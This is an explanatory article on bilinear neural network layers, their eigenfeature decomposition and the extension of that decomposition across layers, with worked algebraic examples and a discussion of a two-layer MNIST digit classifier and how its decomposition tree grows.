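# Building deeper-layer features from earlier-layer eigenfeatures in bilinear networks

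## What are bilinear layers and their eigenfeatures?

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Most layers instead apply one linear map and pass each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A bilinear layer's only nonlinearity is the multiplication, so each output is a quadratic function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of products of two input numbers. The weights for each output can be arranged in a symmetric matrix, and the eigenvectors of these matrices are the layer's eigenfeatures.

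Interest in these layers comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal workings of a trained network produce its answers. Researchers in this field look for features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) that represent something recognisable, such as one stroke of a handwritten digit. They usually find features by running the network on a lot of data and searching the activations for patterns, but eigenfeatures are computed from the weights alone. The method takes about a page of algebra for a single layer. Stacks of layers are much harder to analyse, and the experiments on them so far cover a handful of small image classifiers and some early work towards language models.

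### From ReLU to bilinear

Write x for the input vector. In a standard layer, a matrix W turns x into a list of hidden units, the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero, and a second matrix P mixes the hidden units into outputs:

P max(0, Wx)

A gated linear unit, or GLU, has two matrices W and V where the standard layer has only W, and the activation function σ acts on just one of the two results:

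P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. When σ is the sigmoid, a curve that runs from 0 to 1, the second factor works as a gate that lets through more or less of the first. Take σ away and the bilinear layer remains:

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Bilinear layers were in use before they were applied to interpretability. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) traced them to Mnih and Hinton's 2007 language models, by way of the 2016 paper by Dauphin and colleagues that introduced GLUs. Shazeer also found them competitive in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

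Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed the bilinear layer for another reason: people might be able to understand it. He starts with a ReLU layer written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that keeps the positive entries of Wx and sets the rest to zero. Explaining m(x) in terms of the input would explain which features the layer builds. But the only general way to get m(x) is to run the layer and see which entries were kept, so the explanation is circular. In a bilinear layer, one of the two linear maps takes the place of m(x), and linear maps are among the simplest functions.

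If the input to a bilinear layer is a mixture a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ of two feature directions, the output is a sum of four terms: d₁ with itself, d₂ with itself, and d₁ with d₂ in either order. A hundred active features would give ten thousand terms, but each would involve at most two features, and a researcher could study the terms separately and add them up. A ReLU layer can't be split this way, because whether a unit switches on depends on all the features at once. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have neurons, possibly exponentially more, in which case nobody will ever finish listing them. Sharkey hoped it might be enough to know how a layer builds features out of simpler ones, just as a programmer can understand a program from its code without tracing every possible run. His note was theoretical, and he left it to later experiments to test whether this was realistic.

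### One matrix for each output

Take a single hidden unit, and let w be its row in W and v its row in V. Its value is a product of two numbers, which one can rearrange:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Here wvᵀ is a square table with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, and that entry is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a table an interaction matrix, because it records how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Stacking the tables of all the hidden units and mixing them with P gives a three-way array, the bilinear tensor:

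Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

The entry Bₖᵢⱼ is the weight on xᵢxⱼ in output k. The tensor B computes exactly the same function as the layer, but it is much larger than the weight matrices. A layer with 300 inputs, 300 hidden units and 300 outputs has 270,000 weights in W, V and P, and 27 million entries in B.

Some of that bulk is redundant. The entries in positions (i, j) and (j, i) of an interaction matrix M both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. We can therefore replace M with its symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), which divides the sum evenly between the two positions. The antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ), has no effect because its entries in those positions are negatives of each other and their contributions cancel for every x. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) adds that symmetric tensors and polynomials correspond one to one. Two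 bilinear layers with quite different W and V therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, which makes the symmetrised tensor safer to study than the weight matrices.

Gated units lack this symmetry. A bilinear unit computes the product ab, where a = w·x and b = v·x, so swapping w and v changes nothing. A gated unit applies an activation function to one factor and computes σ(a)b, which is symmetric only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, points out that the ratio σ(z)/z would then have to be constant, which in effect forces σ to be linear. With a ReLU, sigmoid or similar gate, the unit is not a quadratic function of x, and no single matrix describes it.

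The next step is to choose what to explain. An output direction u is a vector in the layer's output space; in a digit classifier it might be the direction that scores the digit 6. Multiply each slice of the symmetrised tensor by the matching entry of u, add up the slices, and the result is one symmetric matrix Q:

Q = Σₖ uₖBₖ, so that u · (layer output) = xᵀQx

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) build the same weighted sum in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* and call it a task-specific operator. The name fits because a different u gives a different Q.

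### The eigendecomposition

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, took Q apart with the spectral theorem. An eigenvector of Q is a vector that Q only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue λ. By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and all their eigenvalues are real numbers. From here on, vᵢ stands for an eigenvector of Q and no longer for a row of V:

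Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and therefore xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each vᵢ is an eigenfeature. Its contribution to the output is the square of the input's projection onto vᵢ, multiplied by λᵢ. For every input, these contributions sum exactly to the layer's output along u.

No term in the sum multiplies two different eigenfeatures, whereas in terms of the raw inputs, a Q with 300 rows can have 44,850 cross interactions, one for each pair of distinct inputs. The terms can also be ranked by the absolute size of their eigenvalues. Keeping only the largest gives the closest matrix to Q with that number of terms, and in trained digit classifiers a few terms preserve nearly all of the accuracy.

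The patterns a network learns need not be at right angles to each other, so the decomposition may split one natural pattern across several eigenfeatures or combine several patterns into one. Eigenfeatures are also guaranteed to be at right angles only when they come from the same Q. Those for the digit 6 can overlap to any degree with those for the digit 9, because each set comes from its own matrix.

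### A case with two inputs

The smallest interesting layer has two inputs and one hidden unit that multiplies them, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The table wvᵀ has a single 1 in its top right corner. Its symmetric part has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the two other positions. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

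For inputs that are either 0 or 1, the contributions are as follows.

| x₁, x₂ | Eigenfeature (1, 1)/√2 | Eigenfeature (1, −1)/√2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two eigenfeatures sum to a logical AND, though neither computes AND by itself. The positive one responds weakly to either input alone and strongly to both together. The negative one responds when the inputs differ, which cancels the positive one's response of ¼ to a single input. Someone who looked only at the top positive eigenfeature would therefore misunderstand the layer. For any single hidden unit, the interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|), which is never negative, and ½(w·v − |w||v|), which is never positive. An output direction can have more than two eigenfeatures only if it draws on several hidden units.

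The second eigenfeature in the table behaves like an exclusive or (XOR), responding to one input or the other but not to both. Pearce and colleagues describe eigenfeatures in general as XOR-like, which they are because v·x is squared. An eigenvector v usually has both positive and negative entries. For an image whose pixels have no negative values, v·x is the overlap with the positive part minus the overlap with the negative part. An image that matches only one part well gives a large square, but if it matches both, the overlaps cancel. The sign of v is arbitrary because v and −v give the same square, so anyone plotting an eigenfeature has to pick one. Whether the feature raises or lowers the output depends only on the sign of λ.

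A ReLU unit is active on one side of a plane and zero on the other. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a squared unit, which is near zero in a slab around a plane through the origin and grows on both sides, with the same value at x and −x. They note that adding two ReLU directions gives only another direction, whereas squares combine into new shapes. A sum of two squares is constant along ellipses, and a difference is constant along hyperbolas, like the curves on which x₁x₂ has a fixed value. Squaring also makes eigenfeatures ambiguous, because one eigenfeature can stand for two different patterns, one in its positive part and one in its negative part. In a digit classifier, for example, one of the eigenfeatures for the digit 1 combined strokes of two different slants.

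### The constant input

Every term so far is a product of two inputs. A layer of that kind cannot pass on x₁ unchanged or apply a threshold. The remedy is to append a constant 1 to the input, so that x becomes (1, x₁, …, x_d), and to give W and V an extra column each, b and c. These columns act as biases, the constant offsets that most networks have. Multiplying out the two factors gives

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) + c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx) + b ⊙ c

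The first term on the right is quadratic in the original inputs, the next two are linear, and the last is constant. The biases produce both the linear terms and the constant, whereas in an ordinary layer a bias only adds a constant to the sum inside the activation function.

The interaction matrix Q gains one row and one column, and the algebra above still holds. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, interpret the entries of the larger matrix by position. Entries in the first row and column multiply an input by the constant, so they carry the linear terms, except for the corner entry, which is the constant term. Elsewhere, diagonal entries multiply an input by itself, and off-diagonal entries act as gates between two different inputs. In earlier neuroscience work, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of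 inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, developed tools for interpreting quadratic functions with linear terms, partly by analogy with experiments on cells in the cortex.

Linear terms look odd once the eigendecomposition has done its work. Put 1 in place of x₂ in the two-input identity and it becomes

x₁ = ½((x₁ + 1)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − 1)/√2)²

A linear function of one input therefore requires two eigenfeatures, each combining that input with the constant. Because of the constant, these eigenfeatures no longer respond identically to x and −x. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models, which performed no worse without them, but biases helped greatly on a task that required a learned threshold.

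The constant matters more in deep networks. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so without a constant a stack of L layers can only produce products of exactly 2^L inputs (four for two layers, eight for three). Dooms and colleagues argue that this restriction hurts generalisation because real problems often depend on products of fewer inputs. With the constant, the same stack can produce terms of every degree up to 2^L.

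### The question for a second layer

The same algebra applies when x is the output of an earlier bilinear layer instead of an image. The second layer has its own matrix Q for the digit 6. Each eigenfeature of Q is a vector of weights on the first layer's outputs, so it can't be viewed directly as an image.

A second-layer eigenfeature is a vector in the first layer's output space, so it can serve as the output direction u for the first layer, as Pearce and colleagues noted in *Weight-based Decomposition*. The first layer then has an interaction matrix and a set of eigenfeatures for that direction. Substituting the first layer's formula into the second's and multiplying everything out would also be correct, but the result would be close to useless because a 28 by 28 greyscale image has about 16 billion distinct products of four pixels, each of which could have its own coefficient. A deep bilinear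 network has a readable hierarchy in its weights if each later-layer eigenfeature is a short combination of products of simpler, recognisable features from the layer before. But the combinations may be long and tangled, in which case the exact algebra would be of little help to a human reader.

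## How can a later-layer feature be written as products of earlier-layer features?

In a network with two bilinear layers, the first layer turns the input x into a vector h, and the second turns h into the outputs. The score for one output, such as the digit 6, is y = hᵀQh, where Q is the second layer's interaction matrix for that output. To explain the score in terms of x, we have to decompose the first layer as well.

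### The two-layer expansion

Write vᵢ for the eigenfeatures of Q and λᵢ for their eigenvalues. As before,

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)²

The number vᵢ·h is the first layer's output along the direction vᵢ. Each first-layer output hₖ is a quadratic function xᵀBₖx, where Bₖ is its symmetric interaction matrix, so a weighted sum of these outputs is a quadratic function too:

vᵢ·h = xᵀRᵢx, where Rᵢ = Σₖ vᵢₖBₖ

A sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric, so the spectral theorem applies to Rᵢ just as it did to Q. Let wᵢⱼ be the unit eigenvectors of Rᵢ (no longer rows of the weight matrix W) and μᵢⱼ their eigenvalues. Then

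vᵢ·h = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)²

and putting this into the formula for y gives

y = Σᵢ λᵢ[Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)²]² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₘ λᵢμᵢⱼμᵢₘ(wᵢⱼ·x)²(wᵢₘ·x)²

The output is therefore a weighted sum of products of squared first-layer features. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues draw this sum as a tree, with the output at the root, a branch for each vᵢ, and the wᵢⱼ at the ends of the branches. Features multiply only with others on the same branch, and the contributions of the branches are then added.

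Suppose two second-layer eigenfeatures matter, and each has three first-layer eigenfeatures that matter. Each second-layer eigenfeature then contributes six products, three fourth powers and three mixed products, so y is a sum of twelve terms. A person could plot the six first-layer eigenfeatures as images and work through the sum by hand.

The mixed products appear even though both layers are diagonal. Q has no cross terms between the vᵢ, and Rᵢ has none between the wᵢⱼ, but the outer square multiplies each feature on a branch by every other feature on that branch. Because of these products, the network's response to one pattern can depend on whether another is present.

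Signs are harder to interpret with two layers than with one. In a single layer, the sign of λ determines whether an eigenfeature raises or lowers the output. With two layers, the sign of λᵢ determines this for a whole branch, but not for the first-layer features on it. A first-layer feature changes vᵢ·h, and whether that increases or decreases the square depends on the sign vᵢ·h already had. The same stroke can therefore raise the score for 6 in one image and lower it in another. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ also leaves y unchanged but flips the sign of every μᵢⱼ on the branch, so the sign of a first-layer eigenvalue is meaningful only relative to the others on its branch.

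The same formulas cover a constant input if we append a 1 to h as well as to x and treat the 1 in h as one more first-layer output. That output is 1², a quadratic function of (1, x), so the only nonzero entry of its interaction matrix is a 1 in the top-left corner.

Sharkey valued the fact that no term in a single bilinear layer involves more than two features. A stack of two layers loses this property when y is written as a function of x, because its terms can then involve up to four inputs. The property still holds within each layer, since y is pairwise in h and h is pairwise in x.

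### How long are the two descriptions?

Keeping the layers apart also saves a great deal of space. The digit classifiers in *Weight-based Decomposition* first map the pixels linearly onto 300 numbers, and their bilinear layers have 300 inputs, 300 hidden units and 300 outputs. With two such layers and no constant, y is a polynomial in 300 variables whose terms all have degree four. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give the number of distinct terms of degree d in n variables as the binomial coefficient C(n + d − 1, d). For one output, that is

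C(303, 4) = 344,291,325 coefficients

The layered description has one coefficient for each pairwise product of first-layer outputs, or C(301, 2) = 45,150, plus the 270,000 weights of the first layer. The total of 315,150 is less than a thousandth of the number of coefficients in the polynomial. Adding a constant input raises the polynomial's count only to about 349 million. Adding a third layer raises its degree to eight and its count to about 1.8 quadrillion, while the layered description grows by another 270,000 weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the full tensor grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, whereas the number of coefficients in the separate layers grows only linearly with depth.

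The saving is possible because the network can produce only a tiny fraction of all quartic polynomials. With 315,150 adjustable numbers, it cannot set 344 million coefficients independently, so the coefficients must satisfy equations that relate them to one another. Kileel and colleagues work out a small case, a network with two inputs, two hidden units that each square a linear function, and three outputs. The outputs are three quadratics in two variables, with nine coefficients in total. Since all three are linear combinations of the same two squares, one of them is always a combination of the others. The determinant of the 3×3 matrix of coefficients is therefore always zero, and the set of possible outputs has eight dimensions instead of nine. Their networks raise linear functions to a power instead of multiplying two of them, but the difference is small for squares, because ab = ¼(a +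 b)² − ¼(a − b)² and so two squaring units can compute the same product as one bilinear unit.

Someone who had only the 344 million coefficients would have to recover the layers from them. Kileel and colleagues write the output of a deep network as a weighted sum of powers of the polynomials that the layer below computes, which for squares is the formula y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)². Algebraists had only recently begun to study such decompositions, and the paper describes both the theory and the algorithms as mostly wide open. The weights of a trained bilinear network already contain one such decomposition, so nobody has to recover it from the coefficients.

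A list of 315,150 numbers is still too long to read. It becomes readable only if a few products account for most of the output and their features are recognisable, and both depend on how one chooses the features.

### A separate basis for each branch, or one for the whole layer

The coordinates h₁, h₂ and so on are one of infinitely many ways to describe the space between the layers. Multiplying the first layer's outputs by any invertible matrix U, then by U⁻¹ before they enter the second layer, doesn't change what the network computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this gauge symmetry, a term from physics. Sharkey had already remarked that any choice of feature directions would be somewhat arbitrary, and suggested singular vectors or statistically independent directions as candidates.

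The expansion above gives each branch its own first-layer features, the eigenvectors of its own matrix Rᵢ. This makes each branch as simple as it can be, a sum of squares with no interactions between different features. But one output of the 300-dimensional network has up to 300 branches with 300 first-layer eigenfeatures each, or 90,000 features in total. Writing them out takes 27 million numbers, all derived from the first layer's 270,000 weights. The number of features multiplies again with every further layer. Eigenfeatures from different branches can also be nearly the same without being equal, so the researcher has to notice when two branches use essentially the same stroke.

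The alternative is to fix one set of features for the whole layer and describe every branch, and every digit, in terms of it. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues give the rule for translating the weights into any chosen features. Pick a feature of the layer's output, form its interaction matrix M, and pick two features f and g of the layer's input. The strength of their interaction is

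fᵀMg

which gives one number for each combination of an output feature and two input features. If the input features are 300 vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the translation is exact, and the layer has 300 input features in total instead of 90,000. A stroke that appears in the digits 6 and 8 is then literally the same feature in both.

The disadvantage of a shared basis is that most interaction matrices have off-diagonal entries (cross interactions), up to 44,850 for each first-layer output. The ODT algorithm of Dooms and colleagues finds a shared basis by ranking directions by their weight in the whole network, which does not guarantee that these entries will be small. The tree has many features with simple interactions, while the shared basis has few features whose interactions may be complicated, so which one gives the shorter description depends on the network.

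### Why one basis cannot make everything diagonal

It would be convenient to have both advantages, a single set of features in which every interaction matrix of the layer is diagonal. Linear algebra says exactly when this is possible. Two symmetric matrices A and B have a common set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another if and only if they commute, meaning that AB = BA. *Making Laplacians commute* (2013) cites this as well known, and one direction takes a single line. If the columns of V are common eigenvectors, then A = VΛVᵀ and B = VΓVᵀ with Λ and Γ diagonal. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in either order, so

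AB = VΛΓVᵀ = VΓΛVᵀ = BA

Conversely, suppose AB = BA and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α. Then A(Bv) = B(Av) = α(Bv), so Bv is in the same eigenspace of A as v. We can therefore choose eigenvectors of B within each eigenspace of A, and these are also eigenvectors of A.

A bilinear layer has many interaction matrices, one for each output. *Randomized methods for computing joint eigenvalues* (2024) states that one change of basis can diagonalise a family of matrices if and only if each matrix is diagonalisable and every pair commutes. The layer's interaction matrices are symmetric, so each is diagonalisable, and one basis can diagonalise them all if and only if every pair commutes.

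Requiring interaction matrices to commute restricts them severely. A symmetric matrix with 300 rows has 45,150 free entries. If one such matrix has eigenvalues that are all different, any symmetric matrix that commutes with it must have the same eigenvectors, so only its 300 eigenvalues remain free. A layer whose interaction matrices all commute can only rotate its input, square each coordinate and mix the squares linearly. Ordinary training does not push a bilinear layer towards this form.

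The matrices in some layers might still be nearly jointly diagonalizable. *Almost-commuting matrices are almost jointly diagonalizable* (2013) proves that if AB − BA is small for two matrices A and B, some orthonormal basis makes both nearly diagonal, and that the converse also holds. The paper recommends computing the size of AB − BA as a faster alternative to searching for the basis, for example when comparing three-dimensional shapes. For a bilinear layer, one could compute it from the weights alone. But the result concerns two matrices at a time, and a layer with 300 outputs, each with its own matrix, has 44,850 pairs.

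### A worked example

Two inputs are enough to see the choice between the two kinds of basis at work. Let the first layer compute

h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂²

and let the second layer multiply them, so that y = h₁h₂. A person can follow this without any further analysis. The first quantity, h₁, is positive when the inputs have the same sign, and h₂ is positive when x₁ is larger than x₂ in absolute size. The output is positive when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. With h₁ and h₂ as shared features, the second layer consists of one cross interaction.

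The interaction matrices of the first layer are

B₁ = [[0, ½], [½, 0]] and B₂ = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Multiplying them gives B₁B₂ = [[0, −½], [½, 0]], and in the opposite order all the signs flip. The two matrices don't commute, so they have no common eigenbasis. The eigenfeatures of h₂ lie along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of h₁ lie along the diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Turning the coordinates by 45 degrees would make h₁ a difference of two squares, but it would also turn h₂ into a cross interaction.

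Expressing both outputs takes at least three squares, even if the features don't have to be at right angles. Suppose h₁ and h₂ were both weighted sums of the same two squares, p² and q². Then either h₂ would be a multiple of p² alone, or adding some multiple t of h₂ to h₁ would cancel q² and leave only a multiple of p². The matrix of a single square has determinant zero, so either B₂ or B₁ + tB₂ would have determinant zero. But the determinant of B₁ + tB₂ is −(t² + ¼), which is never zero, and the determinant of B₂ isn't zero either.

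Now build the tree. The second layer's matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so its eigenfeatures are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½. This is the same split that turned x₁x₂ into a difference of two squares in the single-layer case:

h₁h₂ = ½((h₁ + h₂)/√2)² − ½((h₁ − h₂)/√2)²

Call the two parts the sum branch and the difference branch. In terms of the inputs, the sum branch squares the quantity (x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂²)/√2, whose matrix is

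R = (1/√2)[[1, ½], [½, −1]]

Its eigenvalues are ±√(5/8), or about ±0.791, and the eigenvector for the positive one is (0.973, 0.230). The difference branch has the same two eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. The table lists all four first-layer eigenfeatures w, with their contributions μ(w·x)² at the input x = (2, 1).

| Branch | Eigenfeature w | Eigenvalue μ | w·x | μ(w·x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
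| Sum | (0.973, 0.230) | 0.791 | 2.176 | 3.744 |
| Sum | (−0.230, 0.973) | −0.791 | 0.514 | −0.209 |
| Difference | (0.230, 0.973) | 0.791 | 1.433 | 1.623 |
| Difference | (0.973, −0.230) | −0.791 | 1.717 | −2.330 |

Up to rounding, the contributions on the sum branch add up to 5/√2 and those on the difference branch to −1/√2. Squaring these totals, multiplying them by ½ and −½ respectively, and adding the results gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. This matches the direct calculation at this input, h₁h₂ = 2 × 3 = 6.

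The tree is exact, and every matrix in it is diagonal, but it is a much worse explanation than "multiply h₁ by h₂". It uses four slanted features, while the shared description uses the two inputs directly. None of the four lies along an axis or a diagonal, so none is an eigenfeature of h₁ or h₂ alone. Two of them, (0.973, 0.230) and (0.973, −0.230), are only 27 degrees apart. Multiplying out the tree gives six products of squared features, and nothing in the list suggests that together they amount to one multiplication. The slant also depends partly on the arbitrary scaling of h. Doubling h₁ and halving its weight in the second layer leaves y unchanged but moves (0.973, 0.230) to (0.924, 0.383).

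The two branches can also hide zeros in the output. At x = (10, 0), h₁ is zero, so the product is clearly zero too. In the tree, the sum branch contributes 2,500 and the difference branch contributes −2,500, which cancel. Dropping the difference branch to simplify the tree would give 6.25 instead of 6 at (2, 1), but 2,500 instead of 0 at (10, 0). The eigenvalues don't predict this difference in error because ½ and −½ have the same magnitude. A diagonal description can therefore be hard to read even though it has no cross interactions within each layer.

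With so few inputs, the raw polynomial, y = x₁³x₂ − x₁x₂³, is also short. Its length becomes a problem only in wide layers. The shared basis is also not always simpler than the tree. If the second layer computed (h₁ + h₂)² instead, the tree would have a single branch with two first-layer features, while the same output written in terms of h₁ and h₂ would have three terms, h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂². In a network with several outputs, the tree could be simpler for one output and the shared basis for another.

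## What happens when eigendecomposition is repeated layer by layer?

The worked example produced a tree with two branches and four first-layer features. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues describe how to build such a tree for a bilinear network of any depth and try it on a two-layer digit classifier. The full tree grows so fast with depth that anyone reading it has to leave most of it out.

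### The algorithm

The classifier has a linear map at each end. An embedding E turns the pixels p into the vector x = Ep that enters the first bilinear layer. An unembedding turns the last layer's output into ten scores, using one vector of weights for each digit. The procedure for a digit runs from the output back to the pixels:

1. Take the digit's unembedding vector u as the output direction for the last bilinear layer, and form the interaction matrix Q.
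2. Compute the eigenfeatures of Q and their eigenvalues.
3. Use each eigenfeature as an output direction for the layer below, and decompose the interaction matrix it gives.
4. Repeat this for every new eigenfeature until the first bilinear layer is done.
5. Multiply each first-layer eigenfeature w by Eᵀ. Since w·(Ep) = (Eᵀw)·p, the result has one weight per pixel and can be displayed as an image.

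To compute a score with the finished tree, work upwards from the first-layer features, as in the two-layer expansion. A third layer adds one more round of squaring and summing:

y = Σᵢ λᵢ[Σⱼ μᵢⱼ[Σₖ νᵢⱼₖ(wᵢⱼₖ·x)²]²]²

where λ, μ and ν are the eigenvalues of the third, second and first layers.

A decompiler turns a program's machine code back into something a programmer can read. Pearce and colleagues call the tree a decompiled network because it shows which features interact, and where. Two input features interact only in the layer where their branches join. In the three-layer formula, the second layer multiplies two first-layer features if they sit under the same second-layer eigenfeature, because it squares their sum. If they have different parents but the same third-layer ancestor, the third layer multiplies them. If their paths meet only at the score, the score adds their contributions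 and they never interact. The expanded polynomial in the pixels doesn't show which layer made which product.

Every eigendecomposition in the full tree is exact, so the tree gives the network's exact score for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training data. Pearce and colleagues contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Those features depend on the data used to find them and leave part of the activations unexplained.

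Matching a network's outputs is weaker than matching the steps that lead to them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. The full tree does well on both. The sum beneath each second-layer eigenfeature is a projection of the first layer's real output h, and the 300 eigenfeatures of one digit form a complete basis, so their sums are enough to reconstruct h. But the tree is much more repetitive than the network, because it recomputes h for each digit, while the network computes h once for all ten.

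### A two-layer digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained their classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. It had two bilinear layers of width 300 and no biases or normalisation layers (which rescale the activations). They applied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and added random noise to the input of every layer. The noise had a third of the standard deviation of the input's entries. They hoped it would force each layer to pass on strong, robust features.

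The second layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue for each digit. Pearce and colleagues label these P and N. Each has first-layer eigenfeatures of both signs beneath it, which makes four groups. The pictures for the digit 6 look like this:

| Group | Second-layer eigenvalue | First-layer eigenvalues | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | Positive | Positive | Sharp lines specific to a 6 |
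| P− | Positive | Negative | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| N+ | Negative | Positive | Sharp lines that don't belong to a 6 |
| N− | Negative | Negative | Vague shapes resembling a 6 |

The pictures for 9 show the same arrangement, and the authors report the pattern across the digits. They suggest that this arrangement helps the network tell real sixes from lookalikes. Another digit that resembles a 6 would match the vague shapes in N−, and the N branch would lower its score. It would be less likely to match the sharp lines in P+, so P+ would do little to offset the reduction. A real 6 would also activate N−, but it would activate some of P+ strongly enough to outweigh the effect of N−.

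To see whether the algebra could work this way, let P+, P−, N+ and N− also stand for the total strength of each group's response to an image, ignoring signs. If the two second-layer eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the two branches together contribute

(P+ − P−)² − (N+ − N−)²

The numbers in the next table are invented, but they follow the hypothesis.

| Image | P+ | P− | N+ | N− | Contribution to the score for 6 |
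|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Vague lookalike | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Clear example of another digit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| Vague shape unlike a 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The first three rows come out as expected, but in the last row a vague shape that looks nothing like a 6 gets a higher score for 6, because squaring removes the minus sign from P+ − P−. The hypothesis doesn't cover such images. They may be rare among handwritten digits, or another digit may score even higher, in which case the classifier would still reject the 6.

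There is a simpler way to read the same four groups. A difference of two squares is a product, a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so the contribution equals

[(P+ + N−) − (P− + N+)] × [(P+ + N+) − (P− + N−)]

The first bracket compares shapes that resemble a 6 with shapes that don't, and the second compares sharp lines with vague shapes. If this reading of the pictures is right, the network is multiplying "looks like a 6" by "has sharp lines", and the eigendecomposition has split this multiplication into two branches, as it did with h₁h₂. When the eigenvalues differ in size, the grouping stays the same but the two branches get different weights.

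Both readings come from looking at pictures, and neither is established. Pearce and colleagues did not measure how strongly real lookalikes activate N−. An ablation, which removes part of a model and measures the effect, would test their hypothesis by setting the eigenvalues in N− to zero for the digit 6 and rerunning the test images. If it is right, more lookalikes should then pass as sixes, while real sixes should keep their label. Removing P+ should impair recognition of real sixes much more than it affects lookalikes. A control that removes equally strong features from elsewhere in the tree would show whether the effect is specific to these groups.

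Some evidence from a single-layer model suggests that negative eigenfeatures can settle a close decision. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce et al.) examines a badly drawn 5 for which the positive eigenfeatures gave about equal support to 5, 6 and 8. The model answered correctly because the negative eigenfeatures suppressed 5 much less than the others. In the paper's other example, a 2 that resembled a 7, the negative eigenfeatures mattered little and the model answered 7. These two images don't show how common either case is.

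### How fast the tree grows

The tree for one output of a two-layer network already has up to 90,000 first-layer features. With ten classes and L layers of width 300, the total is 10 × 300^L. Keeping only k eigenfeatures at each step reduces this to 10 × k^L.

| Eigenfeatures kept at each step | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 900,000 | 270 million | 81 billion |
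| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 270 | 810 |

Depth is the main reason the full tree gets so large. Doubling the width of a three-layer network makes its full tree eight times as large, whereas adding a fourth layer makes it 300 times as large.

Most of the three-layer tree's 270 million features are redundant, because they all lie in the same 300-dimensional space and at most 300 of them can be linearly independent. The procedure produces so many because it decomposes the first layer 900,000 times, each time for a different output direction.

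A tree that a computer could store might still be useless as an explanation. Gauderis and colleagues point out that splitting a model into simpler parts makes each part easier to describe but enlarges the diagram of how they fit together. If the diagram grows exponentially, they argue, nobody can combine all its interactions to work out the model's behaviour. A reader has to follow how the features combine as well as what each one is. With ten eigenfeatures kept at each step, a two-layer tree has 100 first-layer features for one digit, but the digit's score is a sum of 550 products of them.

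### What pruning by eigenvalue can miss

Pearce and colleagues propose using eigenvalue size to find the most important parts of the tree. This works well in a single-layer model, where ten eigenfeatures per digit are enough for nearly full accuracy. They did not report the accuracy of a pruned two-layer tree, and there are mathematical reasons to expect pruning to work less well there.

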